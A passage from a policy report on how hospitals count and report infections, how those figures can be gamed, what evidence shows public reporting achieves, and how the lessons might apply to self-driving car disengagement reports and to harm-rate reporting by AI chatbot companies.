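CDC's seven-day window should rule out that claim for a urinary infection whose symptoms begin a week after the test, so the tactic works only if nobody checks. *C. difficile* reporting is more vulnerable, because a laboratory result alone defines a case. A hospital could screen everyone on arrival and then, if a carrier later developed diarrhea, treat the patient without ordering another test. Singh and colleagues point out that this would reduce reported cases and could harm patients, but that nobody knows whether hospitals do it.

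There is much less to be said for this practice as medicine. Routinely testing healthy carriers leads to unnecessary treatment and encourages antibiotic resistance.

### Finding another source

An infection doesn't count as a CLABSI if staff can show that it spread from another part of the body. *Using interprofessional collaboration to reduce reported rates of central-line–associated bloodstream infection* (Musgrove, Ruby and colleagues, 2024) describes a surgical intensive care unit in Detroit where a team looked for such sources early enough to document them. The team also canceled unnecessary blood cultures and had lines removed sooner. The unit's CLABSI rate fell by 82%, from 1.78 to 0.33 per 1,000 line-days. Over about two years, the team attributed the infections of 37 patients with central lines to other parts of the body.

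It is unclear how much of the fall in CLABSIs came from prevention. Bloodstream infections from all sources fell by only 26% per patient-day. Prevention alone could have produced both declines if CLABSIs had originally made up about 30% of the unit's bloodstream infections and the rest had stayed constant. Reattribution could also explain much of the fall in CLABSIs. Musgrove and colleagues did not measure whether patients did better.

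At least one patient probably benefited from the search that removed her case from the hospital's count. The team noticed signs of inflammation in an old scan of her spine, and her doctors then found that she had back pain. An MRI showed a bone infection, so they extended her antibiotics.

But when an infection would otherwise count toward its rate, a hospital has a reason to look for another source and little reason to question one it finds. Infections can be attributed to other sources too often even without that incentive. Of the 147 infections in Kim's study, 30 were attributed to pneumonia under CDC's rules, but the physicians attributed only 17 to it.

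No one has estimated how often hospitals do this to improve their numbers. Talbot and colleagues suggest treating a low CLABSI rate alongside a growing number of infections attributed to other sites as a warning sign. The Detroit unit might well have shown this pattern, so an auditor would still have to read the charts.

### The official warnings

Talbot and colleagues recommended in 2013 that hospitals give the final decision on each case to trained infection staff and stop using vetoes and panels. These staff could still discuss difficult cases among themselves, but only to decide whether a case met CDC's definition. They should also record which criteria each case met or why they excluded it. An independent body should check reported infections, look for unreported ones, and investigate any claim that managers had pressed staff to underreport.

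In October 2015, CDC and CMS issued their joint warning, which reminded hospitals that an official must vouch for the accuracy of the data and that deliberate misreporting may break the law. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services can fine those responsible or exclude them from Medicare, which would ruin most hospitals. The agencies also gave staff a hotline for reporting misconduct, which matters because a staff member may be the only person who knows that a superior overruled a case.

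### How Medicare checks the figures

HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017) examined how Medicare verified the data behind its payments for 2016. The process had four steps:

1. Medicare chose 400 hospitals at random. It could add up to 200 more that had given it some reason for concern.
2. Each hospital sent a list of laboratory cultures from certain units, such as intensive care. Medicare picked out the results that suggested a reportable infection and drew up to 12 of these cases per quarter at random.
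3. The hospital sent the medical records for those cases. Reviewers checked whether its reports to CDC matched the records.
4. Medicare combined the infection results with a separate check on treatment, such as whether heart attack patients got the right drugs on time. A hospital passed if its overall match rate was above 75% by more than a margin of error, and failed if it was below 75% by more than that margin.

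Of the 449 hospitals Medicare checked, 443 passed. The six that failed lost 0.6% of their Medicare payments. They were also excluded from a program that raises or lowers payments according to quality, so a hospital with poor results could avoid that program's penalty by failing the check.

The pass rate was nearly 99%, but the test was lenient. Suppose reviewers check 25 suspicious cultures, of which 10 are reportable infections. A hospital that reports five of the 10 and correctly omits the other 15 cases matches the records in 20 of 25 cases, or 80%, despite missing half of the infections. This assumes that correctly omitted cases count as matches, as the inspector general's description of the match rate implies. Good results on the treatment measures could raise the overall score further.

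Medicare did have a separate rule for such hospitals. It added 49 to the random sample that year, 25 of them because an earlier check had found that they failed to report at least half of their infections. It added none for suspicious patterns in their data, although its staff had identified 96 hospitals with such patterns. According to Michigan Public's *Medicare Didn't Investigate Suspicious Reports of Hospital Infections* (2017), these patterns could include a sudden change in results, an improbably low rate, or claims that nearly all infections had begun before admission. A hospital can have unusual data for innocent reasons, and because Medicare didn't investigate the patterns, nobody knows how many of the 96 were cheating.

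The process also had gaps that a larger sample would not have fixed. Medicare never verified the number of line-days, so a hospital could have lowered its rate by overstating them. Hospitals compiled the lists of cultures themselves and could have left some out. As with the states' chart reviews, the lists also missed infections that nobody had tested for.

The inspector general recommended that Medicare use statistical analysis to choose more hospitals for review, and Medicare agreed. To do this well, Medicare needed data on individual patients, which at the time went only to CDC. Medicare still depends partly on hospitals, because those selected for review list their own positive blood cultures for one drug-resistant bacterium on CMS's *Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus Aureus (MRSA) Validation Template*, a form for the 2027 payment year.

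### Letting software make the decision

CDC has developed a measure that leaves less to human judgment, called hospital-onset bacteremia and fungemia. It counts cases in which bacteria or fungi first appear in the blood during a hospital stay, whatever their source. According to CDC's *Hospital Onset Bacteremia*, software identifies these events from electronic health records and reports them automatically. No panel can veto a case, and a hospital gains nothing by attributing an infection to the lungs instead of the central line. The measure also covers far more harm, because CLABSIs make up less than 10% of hospital-onset bloodstream infections, according to Singh and colleagues.

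Hospitals could still lower their numbers by ordering fewer blood cultures. Lin and Bonten warned in 2012 that laboratory-based measures have this weakness, because doctors who know about a campaign against infections may order fewer tests. CDC's *2026 NHSN Bacteremia and Fungemia Protocol* separates infections that began in the community from those that began in the hospital, so taking a culture at admission could also move a case from one group to the other.

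CDC has a first version of the new measure and a protocol for 2026. Hospitals still report CLABSIs, and Medicare's 1% penalty relies on them. Singh and colleagues expected the new measure to eventually replace or complement the CLABSI measure.

### California's disengagement reports

Disengagement counts for self-driving cars are a documented AI example of a safety figure that depends on the reporter's discretion. From 2014, California required companies testing these cars to report each year how often the cars "disengaged". A disengagement meant that the self-driving system had failed, or that safety required the test driver to take over immediately, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

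The second condition left much to judgment. If a test driver grabs the wheel because a cyclist is wobbling nearby, someone has to decide whether safety required it. A company with cautious drivers would report more disengagements than one with the same software whose drivers waited longer. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, which would make testing more dangerous. These are inferences from the definition, not evidence that any company did so. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) states that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

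The reports also covered only part of the driving, because the state's rule excluded cars with less advanced automation, tests outside the state, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company must have before it can charge passengers. A company's cars therefore left the disengagement figures when they began to carry paying passengers, without any manipulation by the company. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, while all companies together logged about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

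On April 28, 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with reports of more specific events. One is hard braking during testing, defined as slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour), with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Companies must also report when a driverless car, whether deployed or in testing, gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to move it. The state had previously learned of such cases only from the news and social media. Companies must report the total mileage of their deployed and test vehicles as well.

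Sensors can measure braking without relying on human judgment, but a company could program its cars to brake just below the threshold for being counted. That would be an improvement if the cars had been braking hard for no reason, but dangerous if they needed to stop. Hospitals face the same ambiguity when they order fewer blood cultures.

Companies can also conceal harm outright. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked the person into its path. California withdrew Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began. A rule giving investigators the complete recording might have prevented that, though a better definition would not have.

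### The same routes at an AI company

The hospital practices have plausible counterparts at companies that run chatbots. The ones below are inferred from the hospital record, and no company is known to have used them to lower a harm rate.

| Hospital practice | Possible AI counterpart | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering fewer cultures | Raising a classifier's threshold | Conversations that score just below it |
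| Overruling a case or finding another source | Relabeling cases as fiction | Whether "fiction" grows as cases fall |
| Testing patients on admission | Labeling new users as already in crisis | Whether independent reviewers agree with the labels |
| Leaving unusual patients out of the count | Refusing risky users | How often the product refuses, and whom |
| Not counting infections after discharge | Moving products outside the reporting boundary | Total use inside and outside it |
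| Treating without a culture | Keeping no logs | Share of use that leaves no record |

Raising the classifier's threshold would be the easiest change to disguise. One of the two classifiers compared earlier flagged 1,899 conversations, including 900 of the 1,000 true cases, while the other flagged 600, including 500 true cases. A company could move from the first result to the second just by raising its threshold. If it published only the cases its reviewers confirmed, its harm rate would fall by 44% although the chatbot had not changed. The company could present this as progress, because a larger share of the flags would be correct and its reviewers would have two-thirds less to read.

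An auditor could catch this with little work if the company kept the classifier's scores. The 400 lost cases are all among the 1,299 conversations that the old threshold flagged and the new one doesn't, so a random sample of 100 of those should contain about 31 cases. A random sample of 100 from all the unflagged conversations would probably contain none.

Relabeling cases as fiction resembles a clinical veto. Some of the new labels will be correct, but company reviewers who reread only the flagged conversations can remove cases but not add any. They should also reread a sample of the conversations already excluded as fiction.

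Labeling users early could help a chatbot respond to them with more care. But a company that applied the label too loosely would raise its predicted harm, which would improve its risk-adjusted ratio without helping anyone.

Refusing risky users might reduce harm or just move it elsewhere. A chatbot that answered every mention of suicide with a hotline number and ended the conversation would produce very few faulty responses. That may be the right choice for a product that handles these conversations badly. But some users would lose the only place they had been willing to talk, and the harm rate would not count any harm that came to them afterward.

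A company could move a product outside the reporting boundary simply by licensing its model to another firm that runs the riskiest app. California's deployment permits show that a boundary can exclude most use even when nobody is trying to evade it. Companies have an honest reason to keep no logs, since deleting conversations protects users' privacy. But auditors can't reread deleted conversations, so a company that deleted its riskiest ones could report a low rate that nobody could check.

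## Whether public reporting reduced hospital infections

US rates of central line-associated bloodstream infection (CLABSI) fell by 44% between 2008 and 2016, according to *Prevention of Catheter-Related Infections and Complications*. It is unclear how much of this fall was due to public reporting. More states began to publish hospitals' rates in those years, and then Medicare did too, but hospitals were also adopting better ways to insert and care for lines. Some of the fall may also have come from changes in how hospitals counted infections.

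A reporting program can change several things at once, and each could reduce infections in its own way:

| What changes | How it could reduce infections |
|---|---|
| Staff start counting infections | They notice a problem, or take more care because someone is watching |
| The hospital privately learns how it compares with others | Doctors and managers find out where they are weak |
| Anyone can look up the hospital's rate | Patients go elsewhere, or managers act to protect its reputation |
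| Payment depends on the rate | Prevention becomes more profitable |

*Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways publication can improve care: patient choice, concern for reputation, and the discovery of weak spots. A hospital could discover its weak spots just as easily from a confidential report, so publication adds something only if patients switch hospitals or managers fear embarrassment.

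One law often starts several of these changes at once. Before Ohio required public reports of *C. difficile* infections, many hospitals in the Cleveland area either did not count them or were reluctant to share their rates, according to *Multihospital Outbreak of Clostridium difficile Infection, Cleveland, Ohio, USA*. If infections fell after a law like that, counting them might have contributed as much as publishing the rates.

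### State reporting laws

*Impact of State Reporting Laws on Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection Rates* (Liu, Herzig and colleagues, 2016) reports the most favorable US result. The study used data from 475 adult intensive care units in 244 hospitals between 2006 and 2012. After adjusting for the nationwide decline, it found that rates of these infections were 34% lower in states with reporting laws (an incidence rate ratio of 0.66). The difference appeared about six months before a law took effect and lasted more than six and a half years afterward.

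Hospitals learn about a law before it takes effect, so they may well have started preparing early. If so, patients reading the results can't have caused the first improvement, because there were no results yet. Liu and colleagues think the likely causes were changes in how units used central lines or more resources for infection control. Another possibility is that some of these states launched prevention campaigns at about the same time as their laws.

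A bigger problem is that the infection counts came from the hospitals' own reports to CDC. A law that gave hospitals a reason to undercount would produce the same pattern as a law that prevented infections. Connecticut's hospitals, for example, missed about half of their CLABSIs in the first year of mandatory reporting. State chart reviews could also have biased the results in the other direction, by raising hospitals' counts and hiding some of the improvement. The estimate of how long the effect lasted is even less reliable. The average unit contributed only about 36 months of data, so that estimate mostly compares different units at different times.

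*Influence of State Laws Mandating Reporting of Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Pakyz and Edmond, 2015) found that standardized infection ratios at 159 academic medical centers did not differ significantly with state reporting requirements. The study compared 92 centers in states whose laws required hospitals to submit data and the state to publish it by hospital, 33 in states with weaker laws, and 34 in states with no law.

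But Pakyz and Edmond took the ratios from Hospital Compare, Medicare's public website, where Medicare required hospitals to publish their results even in states with no law. The study shows that a state law made little difference on top of federal publication, at least among academic hospitals, but it is much weaker evidence on whether publication reduces infections. Because the data came from a single point in time, the study also can't show whether the laws had brought states with high rates down to the average.

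Data on children's hospital stays show no benefit from public reporting either. From 2000–2003 to 2009, CLABSI rates estimated from billing records fell by 88% in states that never required public reports, by 90% in states that began by 2006, and by 74% in states that began by 2009. Because the declines were so large in every group, changes in how hospitals coded these infections probably explain much of them, and would make a modest effect of public reporting hard to detect.

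In neonatal intensive care units, the laws seem to have affected staff practices more than infection rates. Zachariah, Reagan and colleagues (2014), in *The Association of State Legal Mandates for Data Submission*, found that units in states with mandates were more likely to follow CLABSI prevention practices at least 95% of the time. The difference was smaller where mandates had been in force longer, and infection rates were no lower overall in states with mandates. County Health Rankings' *Public reporting of health care-associated infections*, which grades the evidence for health policies, cites the same study as a sign of lower rates among the smallest babies. It gives public reporting only its "expert opinion" grade, which means that credible experts recommend it but research on its effects is limited.

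*Public Reporting of Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Perez, 2017) found no significant difference in *C. difficile* infection rates before and after state mandates. Hospitals were switching to a more sensitive genetic test during this period, which could have hidden an improvement. Perez also found no link between reporting laws and how well hospitals' leaders and culture supported infection prevention, based on data from an existing survey. This is weak evidence against the idea that publication works by getting managers' attention.

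### Pennsylvania's two infection rates

Black (2012), in *Public reporting of HAI rates*, compared the rates that Pennsylvania's hospitals reported with rates estimated from their billing records. By the billing estimates, Pennsylvania's CLABSI rate fell 14% from 2003 to 2008, while the rate in comparison states rose 9%. Pennsylvania's 2008 rate was therefore about a fifth lower than if it had followed the other states, and public reporting may explain the difference. Most of the drop came from the third of hospitals with the highest reported rates. Those hospitals had the most to fear from publication, but unusually high rates also tend to fall toward the average on their own.

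The rates that hospitals reported to the state fell much faster, by 40% between 2005 and 2007. Black takes the difference as a sign of gaming, meaning that hospitals counted infections less strictly over time. If infections fell by 14%, the share that hospitals reported must have dropped by about 30% to produce a 40% fall in the reported rates.

That calculation is rough, because the two figures cover different years and billing records miss many infections. Still, this is the most informative of the state studies, because it suggests that publication can both reduce infections and distort the figures. Based on the published rates alone, the program would have seemed nearly three times as successful as the billing records suggest.

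Black also warned that a national mandate would end the state experiments that could show which kinds of reporting work. The laws probably reduced infections in some adult intensive care units, but by less than the hospitals' own reports imply.

### Ontario's monthly reports

The evidence from Ontario is better because researchers there had data that did not depend on the reporting program. From September 2008, the province required every acute care hospital to report its *C. difficile* infections each month and posted the results online. It attached no financial reward or penalty at first.

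In *Reduction in Clostridium difficile Infection Rates after Mandatory Hospital Public Reporting*, Daneman, Stukel and colleagues (2012) estimated what the infection rate would have been without the program. They took six and a half years of hospital discharge records and modeled the rate from patients' ages, the type of hospital, the time of year and how many antibiotics doctors had prescribed in the province over the previous 12 months, then projected the model forward. Antibiotics matter because they kill the gut bacteria that normally keep *C. difficile* in check.

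For 2009, the model predicted 7,327 cases and hospitals recorded 5,417, a reduction of 26.7% (95% confidence interval 21.4% to 31.6%). Hospitals had slightly more cases than predicted in the first three months, but the number gradually fell to 41% below the prediction by December 2009. This is roughly what we would expect if hospitals needed time to improve their cleaning and isolate infected patients sooner.

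Daneman and colleagues also checked two kinds of infection that the program should not have affected, urinary tract infections and food-borne infections such as *Salmonella*. Neither changed when reporting began, so a general change in how hospitals recorded infections is an unlikely explanation.

Some doubts remain about the size and cause of the reduction. Part of the 26.7% is an increase that the model predicted but that did not happen. The actual rate fell 17%, from 10.79 cases per 10,000 patient-days in 2007 to 8.92 in 2009. There was no comparison province, and a less dangerous strain of the bacterium could have become more common. The discharge records were independent of the hospitals' reports, but both depended on laboratory tests, so both would have shown fewer cases if doctors had started ordering fewer tests. Daneman and colleagues think this is unlikely, because a hospital that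 overlooked cases would risk a larger outbreak.

Patients probably had little to do with the improvement, since the reports were hard to find on the province's website. Daneman and colleagues think it more likely that publication led hospitals to give *C. difficile* higher priority. All hospitals had also received guidelines for preventing it. Ontario introduced standard counting and publication together, so the study can't show whether confidential reports would have worked as well.

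### England's MRSA targets

England had an even larger fall, with even more possible causes. In 2001 it required hospitals to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists common antibiotics. Reported cases fell by 87%, from 7,291 in 2001/02 to 924 in 2012/13, according to *Zero tolerance for healthcare-associated MRSA bacteraemia*. The government published individual hospitals' results, and in November 2004 it told hospitals to cut these infections by 60% by April 2008. Hospitals also ran hand-washing campaigns, screened patients for MRSA and isolated carriers.

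Mandatory counting did not reduce infections quickly everywhere. *Impact of universal screening on MRSA bacteremias* describes a hospital group in northeast England where infections rose from 2002 to a peak of 75 in 2005/06. The Department of Health then helped the group start an improvement program. Fines cannot explain the fall in infections, because England introduced financial penalties for MRSA cases only in 2014, according to *Comparison of governance approaches for the control of antimicrobial resistance*.

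The national target is a more plausible cause, but it may not have started the decline. *Are There Better Methods of Monitoring MRSA Control than Bacteraemia Surveillance?* examines UK hospital data in which MRSA in patients' samples was already becoming less common in late 2003, a year before the target. The bacteria may also have changed. *Prospective genomic surveillance of methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus (MRSA) associated with bloodstream infection* credits surveillance and prevention with a major role but does not rule this out.

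England sharply reduced an infection while publishing hospitals' results, but hospitals also had targets and practical help. England's experience gives little reason to think that publication would have achieved this reduction without them.

### Heart surgery, where private feedback came first

Research on deaths after heart surgery comes closer to separating the effect of confidential feedback from the effect of publication. Ontario gave hospitals confidential reports on their bypass patients from 1994 and made the reports public from 1999. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) summarizes findings that risk-adjusted deaths within 30 days of surgery were 29% lower under confidential reporting than in 1991–1993, before reporting began. They fell no further once the reports became public.

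Surgery was improving everywhere in those years, but hospital deaths fell significantly faster in Ontario than in the rest of Canada during the confidential period. This suggests private feedback helped. The faster decline is weaker evidence that publication is useless, because hospitals may have made the easiest improvements before 1999.

New York went straight to publishing death rates around 1990. Among its Medicare patients, deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. Cleveland's hospitals also published their death rates, but deaths there fell no faster than in the rest of Ohio. Michigan, which did not require publication, had nearly twice New York's death rate after procedures to open blocked heart arteries, but the difference disappeared after researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. New York's doctors may have been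 turning away the riskiest patients, or Michigan's patients may simply have been sicker.

Campanella and colleagues pooled ten studies and found 15% fewer deaths with public reporting (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). The ten studies varied widely. Half of the 27 studies in the full review compared the same hospitals before and after publication without a comparison group, so the pooled estimate probably includes some improvement that would have happened without publication. Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 studies and rated the evidence that publication improves care as "moderate", which they defined as more than half of the relevant studies finding a significant benefit, whatever its size.

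### Programs that kept results private

Some of the largest falls in infections happened without publication of individual hospitals' results. CDC's Study on the Efficacy of Nosocomial Infection Control (SENIC) used patients' records to compare infection rates at US hospitals in 1970 and 1975–76. Infections fell by 32% in hospitals with the most effective programs and rose by 18% in hospitals without such programs. Effective programs had organized surveillance and control, a trained physician, and one infection control nurse for every 250 beds, and they told surgeons their own infection rates. SENIC supports feedback as part of a well-staffed program, but it can't show what feedback would do alone.

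Germany's surveillance network gives hospitals their results alongside national benchmarks and does not name them publicly. *Catheter associated urinary tract infections* reports that surveillance with benchmarking alone reduced infections in German intensive care units, though it reduced urinary infections less than bloodstream infections and pneumonia. In the German units described earlier, the typical CLABSI rate fell by three-quarters in nine years while doctors ordered twice as many blood cultures, so less testing can't explain the drop.

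*The Impact of Differences in Surveillance Definitions* attributes the benefit of counting infections to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work more carefully when they know someone is watching. That may be right, but surveillance networks nearly always report results back to hospitals, so it is hard to separate the effect of watching from the effect of feedback. *Expert consensus-based clinical practice guidelines management of intravascular catheters* advises intensive care units to join a surveillance network but classifies this advice as expert opinion.

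In the Michigan intensive care project, which began in 2003, staff washed their hands, covered the patient with sterile drapes, cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, avoided the groin as an insertion site where possible, and removed lines that patients no longer needed. A checklist helped them follow these steps, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped one, and the units received regular reports of their infection rates. The average CLABSI rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 line-days within 18 months.

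The Michigan project had no comparison group, so infections there might have fallen without it. England tried to repeat its success with a program called Matching Michigan. Infections also fell in the units that joined, but they had already been falling, and the decline did not speed up after staff received the training.

Quebec has published its surveillance results every year. *A survey of Preventive Measures Used and their Impact* reports that CLABSI rates there also fell after reporting became mandatory in 2007, in every type of intensive care unit except neonatal units. Since rates fell in both Quebec and Germany, publication does not seem necessary for a large improvement. Its main advantage may be that a public mandate reaches hospitals that would never have volunteered. SENIC's best hospitals and Michigan's units had chosen to work on the problem, while some of Cleveland's hospitals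 were not counting infections until Ohio required it.

### What Medicare's penalties added

Medicare's financial incentives have mostly had no detectable effect on infection rates. In October 2008, Medicare stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain infections it considered preventable. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee, Kleinman and colleagues, 2012) compared infection trends before and after the change in 398 hospitals or health systems. Rates had been falling since long before the policy and kept falling at almost exactly the same pace. The rate ratio was 1.00 for CLABSIs and 1.03 for catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs). Pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not cover, also followed its earlier trend.

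Lee and colleagues found the same result in states without mandatory reporting, which suggests that the explanation is not that public reporting had already achieved whatever improvement was possible. A simpler explanation is that Medicare was still relying on incomplete billing codes, so hospitals had little money at stake.

The penalties that began in October 2014 used CDC's better data. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied 618 hospitals from 2013 to mid-2018. These hospitals' rates were already public, so the study tests the effect of adding financial penalties to public reporting. For CAUTIs, the researchers counted only infections that met the narrower 2015 definition, even in earlier years, so that the change in definition would not look like a drop in infections.

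Under that constant definition, the penalties made no significant difference to CAUTIs. In hospitals that serve many poor patients, CAUTIs immediately fell by 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 23% rise, and the trend afterward was the same as before. Infections after surgery did not improve either. An earlier analysis of 13.6 million catheter-days by the same team, reported by HealthDay (2019), also found no significant effect on CAUTIs.

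Central line-associated bloodstream infections (CLABSIs) rose by 18% to 25% around the time the penalties began. Hsu and colleagues don't blame the penalties, because CDC had just made it harder to attribute a bloodstream infection to an infection elsewhere in the body, so more could be counted as CLABSIs.

Another test of the penalties compares hospitals that only just incurred one with hospitals that only just escaped, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. In Medicare claims from the first year, penalized hospitals had 0.16 fewer hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 stays after the penalty, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval from 0.53 fewer to 0.20 more). Penalized hospitals had averaged 2.72 per 1,000, so the data can't exclude a useful improvement of 10% or 15%. The comparison also measures only the effect of paying a penalty. The threat of a penalty applied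 to every hospital and could have improved them all, which this comparison would miss.

A study of surgical patients in Michigan from 2010 to 2018 found no improvement beyond existing trends, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program is not associated with additional patient safety improvement*. Part of the reason may be that Medicare has generally announced changes to its scoring after the scored period ended, too late for hospitals to respond.

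*C. difficile* is the apparent exception. Medicare added it to the payment programs in October 2016. In *Assessment of Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and In-Hospital Clostridioides difficile Infection Rates* (2021), Alrawashdeh, Rhee and colleagues found an immediate 6% fall in infections that began in the hospital, then a further decline of about 4% per quarter. They describe *C. difficile* as the first hospital infection to improve in association with a Medicare payment policy.

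Between early 2013 and early 2019, quarterly cases that began in the hospital fell by 47% in the 265 hospitals studied, while cases that patients already had when they arrived, which Medicare did not penalize, fell by 42%. Better cleaning and isolation on the wards should mainly have reduced the hospital cases. Alrawashdeh and colleagues think that doctors probably ordered fewer tests for both groups, which may have spared healthy carriers unnecessary antibiotics. Doctors outside hospitals may also have prescribed antibiotics more carefully. Neither explanation strongly supports the idea that penalties made hospital wards safer.

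### When there is a known way to prevent the harm

A hospital can learn from feedback and publication that it has a problem, but its staff still need to know how to fix it. CLABSIs were a good candidate for reporting because the Michigan steps were cheap and any hospital could copy them. With sustained prevention, the CLABSI rate in Israel's intensive care units fell from 7.4 to 2.1 per 1,000 line-days between 2012 and 2019, according to *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection*. Staff can't have achieved this just by attributing infections to other sources, because bloodstream infections of all kinds fell from about 98 to 42 per 10,000 patient-days.

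Knowing how to prevent infections isn't enough. *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units* found that only 7% of surveyed hospitals reported that their staff cleaned their hands at least 95% of the time, and about a third reported a rate below 75%. Publishing harm rates is probably most useful when people know how to prevent a harm but haven't made prevention a priority.

Some AI harms seem to fit that description. OpenAI estimated that one update reduced substandard replies about suicide by 65%, and the newest models in Transluce's tests reinforced delusions far less often than models from two years earlier. Software can find known images of child abuse in training data before a company uses it. A company with a poor record on any of these could improve, and faster than a hospital could, because it can change its model for every user at once, while a hospital has to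 change the habits of hundreds of people, who may slip back. But the improvement could disappear just as quickly with the next model.

AI companies would find it harder to learn from one another, though. Michigan's checklist was public, but the methods and data that companies use to train their models are mostly secret. A company might see that a competitor's chatbot handles suicidal users much better but not know why.

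For other harms, the remedy is uncertain or unwelcome. Nobody has shown that break reminders reduce unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, and a measure that did might also reduce the time people spend with the product. A fraudster's request for a polite email to a bank customer can look identical to an honest one, so a company that refused all such requests would mostly inconvenience honest people. Publishing rates for such harms might encourage research, but in the short run companies could lower the rates most easily by turning away users or counting less carefully.

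### Who would act on published AI rates

Patients seem to have made little use of published hospital figures. In New York, people who chose a top-performing hospital or surgeon for a bypass were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. Yet the number of operations at each hospital hardly changed in the first four years that the figures were published. Prang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which researchers showed some pregnant women the cesarean rates of hospitals. About 7% chose a hospital with a low rate, whether or not they had seen the figures.

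People can switch chatbots much more easily than hospitals, since an ambulance crew or insurer may decide which hospital they use. But someone in a crisis is unlikely to consult a table of harm rates, and most other people would probably ignore a risk of one in several thousand conversations. Parents choosing a chatbot for a child may be the most likely to read the rates closely.

Business buyers have more reason to look at reported harm rates. Health plans in New York were less likely to sign contracts with surgeons whose patients died more often than expected. A school district could likewise compare chatbots before buying one and write a maximum harm rate into the contract. But it would need rates for students, which might be very different from a company's overall rate. Buyers would also care most about harms they might have to pay for, and they would not have to pay for many harms to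 strangers.

Insurers could charge a company more if its products did more harm, as they do with drivers. They already have claims for self-driving cars, but for chatbots they would first need evidence that a higher rate of faulty responses leads to more or larger claims. Insurers could also demand the figures privately, so companies wouldn't have to publish them.

A regulator could investigate companies with unusually high rates or set targets, as England did for MRSA. Targets can work quickly when managers control the result. After England began publishing star ratings for its hospitals, the number of patients who had waited 9 to 12 months for treatment fell by 67%. AI companies have similar control over how their chatbots reply, but they also control how bad replies are counted. A target without independent checks could therefore easily repeat Pennsylvania's experience.

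If a chatbot's reply contributed to a death, the family's lawyers could cite the company's published harm rate as evidence that the company knew about the danger. That might push the company to fix the problem before anyone sued, but it might also lead the company's own lawyers to advise against investigating it too closely.

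## Designs for an AI reporting scheme and the objections to them

Whether a company's lawyers discourage it from looking for harm depends partly on who produces its figures and who sees them. There are at least four ways to arrange this:

- In a public ranking, each company counts its own harm under shared definitions, and anyone can compare the results. Hospitals work this way.
- In a confidential exchange, companies send the same figures to a regulator, which shows each one how it compares with unnamed peers.
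- In own-trend reporting, each company publishes a regular series about its own products, and nobody compares companies.
- In independent measurement, an outside body applies one method to every company's traffic and publishes the results.

| Premise | Public ranking | Confidential exchange | Own-trend reporting | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms can be defined | All reviewers must agree | All reviewers must agree | Each company needs a stable definition | One team applies one definition |
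| Exposure can be counted | Same unit everywhere | Same unit everywhere | Same unit every year | The outside body draws the sample |
| Cases can be found | Equally well at every company | Equally well, though peers can discuss errors | Equally well every year | Same method, but it may work better at some companies |
| Companies can be fairly compared | Essential | Needed, but mistakes cost less | Not needed, though users change over time | Essential |
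| Reports can be trusted | Strong reason to undercount | Weaker reason to undercount | Company may choose flattering measures | Company may still withhold records |
| Publication makes products safer | Through buyers and reputation | No publication, so only through regulators and peers | Through weak public pressure | Through buyers and reputation |

### Who would have to be trusted

Parents and school districts could use a public ranking to see which chatbot does less harm, provided that the companies' figures were comparable. But a company could improve its rank by raising its classifier's threshold or relabeling cases as fiction, so readers would have to trust the reviewers at every company. There are also only a handful of large developers, and one of them would always come last, even if the differences were due to chance.

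A confidential exchange gives companies less reason to cheat. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable, since people are reluctant to report mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The usual model for a system meant to help an industry learn is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator had NASA run it because NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received over 2 million reports since 1975.

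But when the railroad regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of 800 railroad companies joined. AI companies might well behave more like railroads than airlines, because they compete fiercely and rarely share technical details. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes one narrow precedent, an agreement in which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, security threats and dangerous capabilities. The agreement does not cover everyday harms to users, and it is unclear how much the companies use it.

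A law could make the exchange compulsory, and Germany's hospitals improved under confidential benchmarking. But a company could still ignore a bad result without the public finding out. The public would have to trust the regulator to act, and Wei and Heim warn that regulators sometimes avoid collecting reports that might make them look bad.

Own-trend reporting would be the easiest to start. It would show whether a product was improving by its maker's own measure, without any adjustment for differences between companies. But a company's users can change over time, which is one reason Anthropic could not explain the rise in its own feedback data. The company could also choose a flattering measure or baseline, or quietly change its classifier, so the public would have to trust it to keep its method constant.

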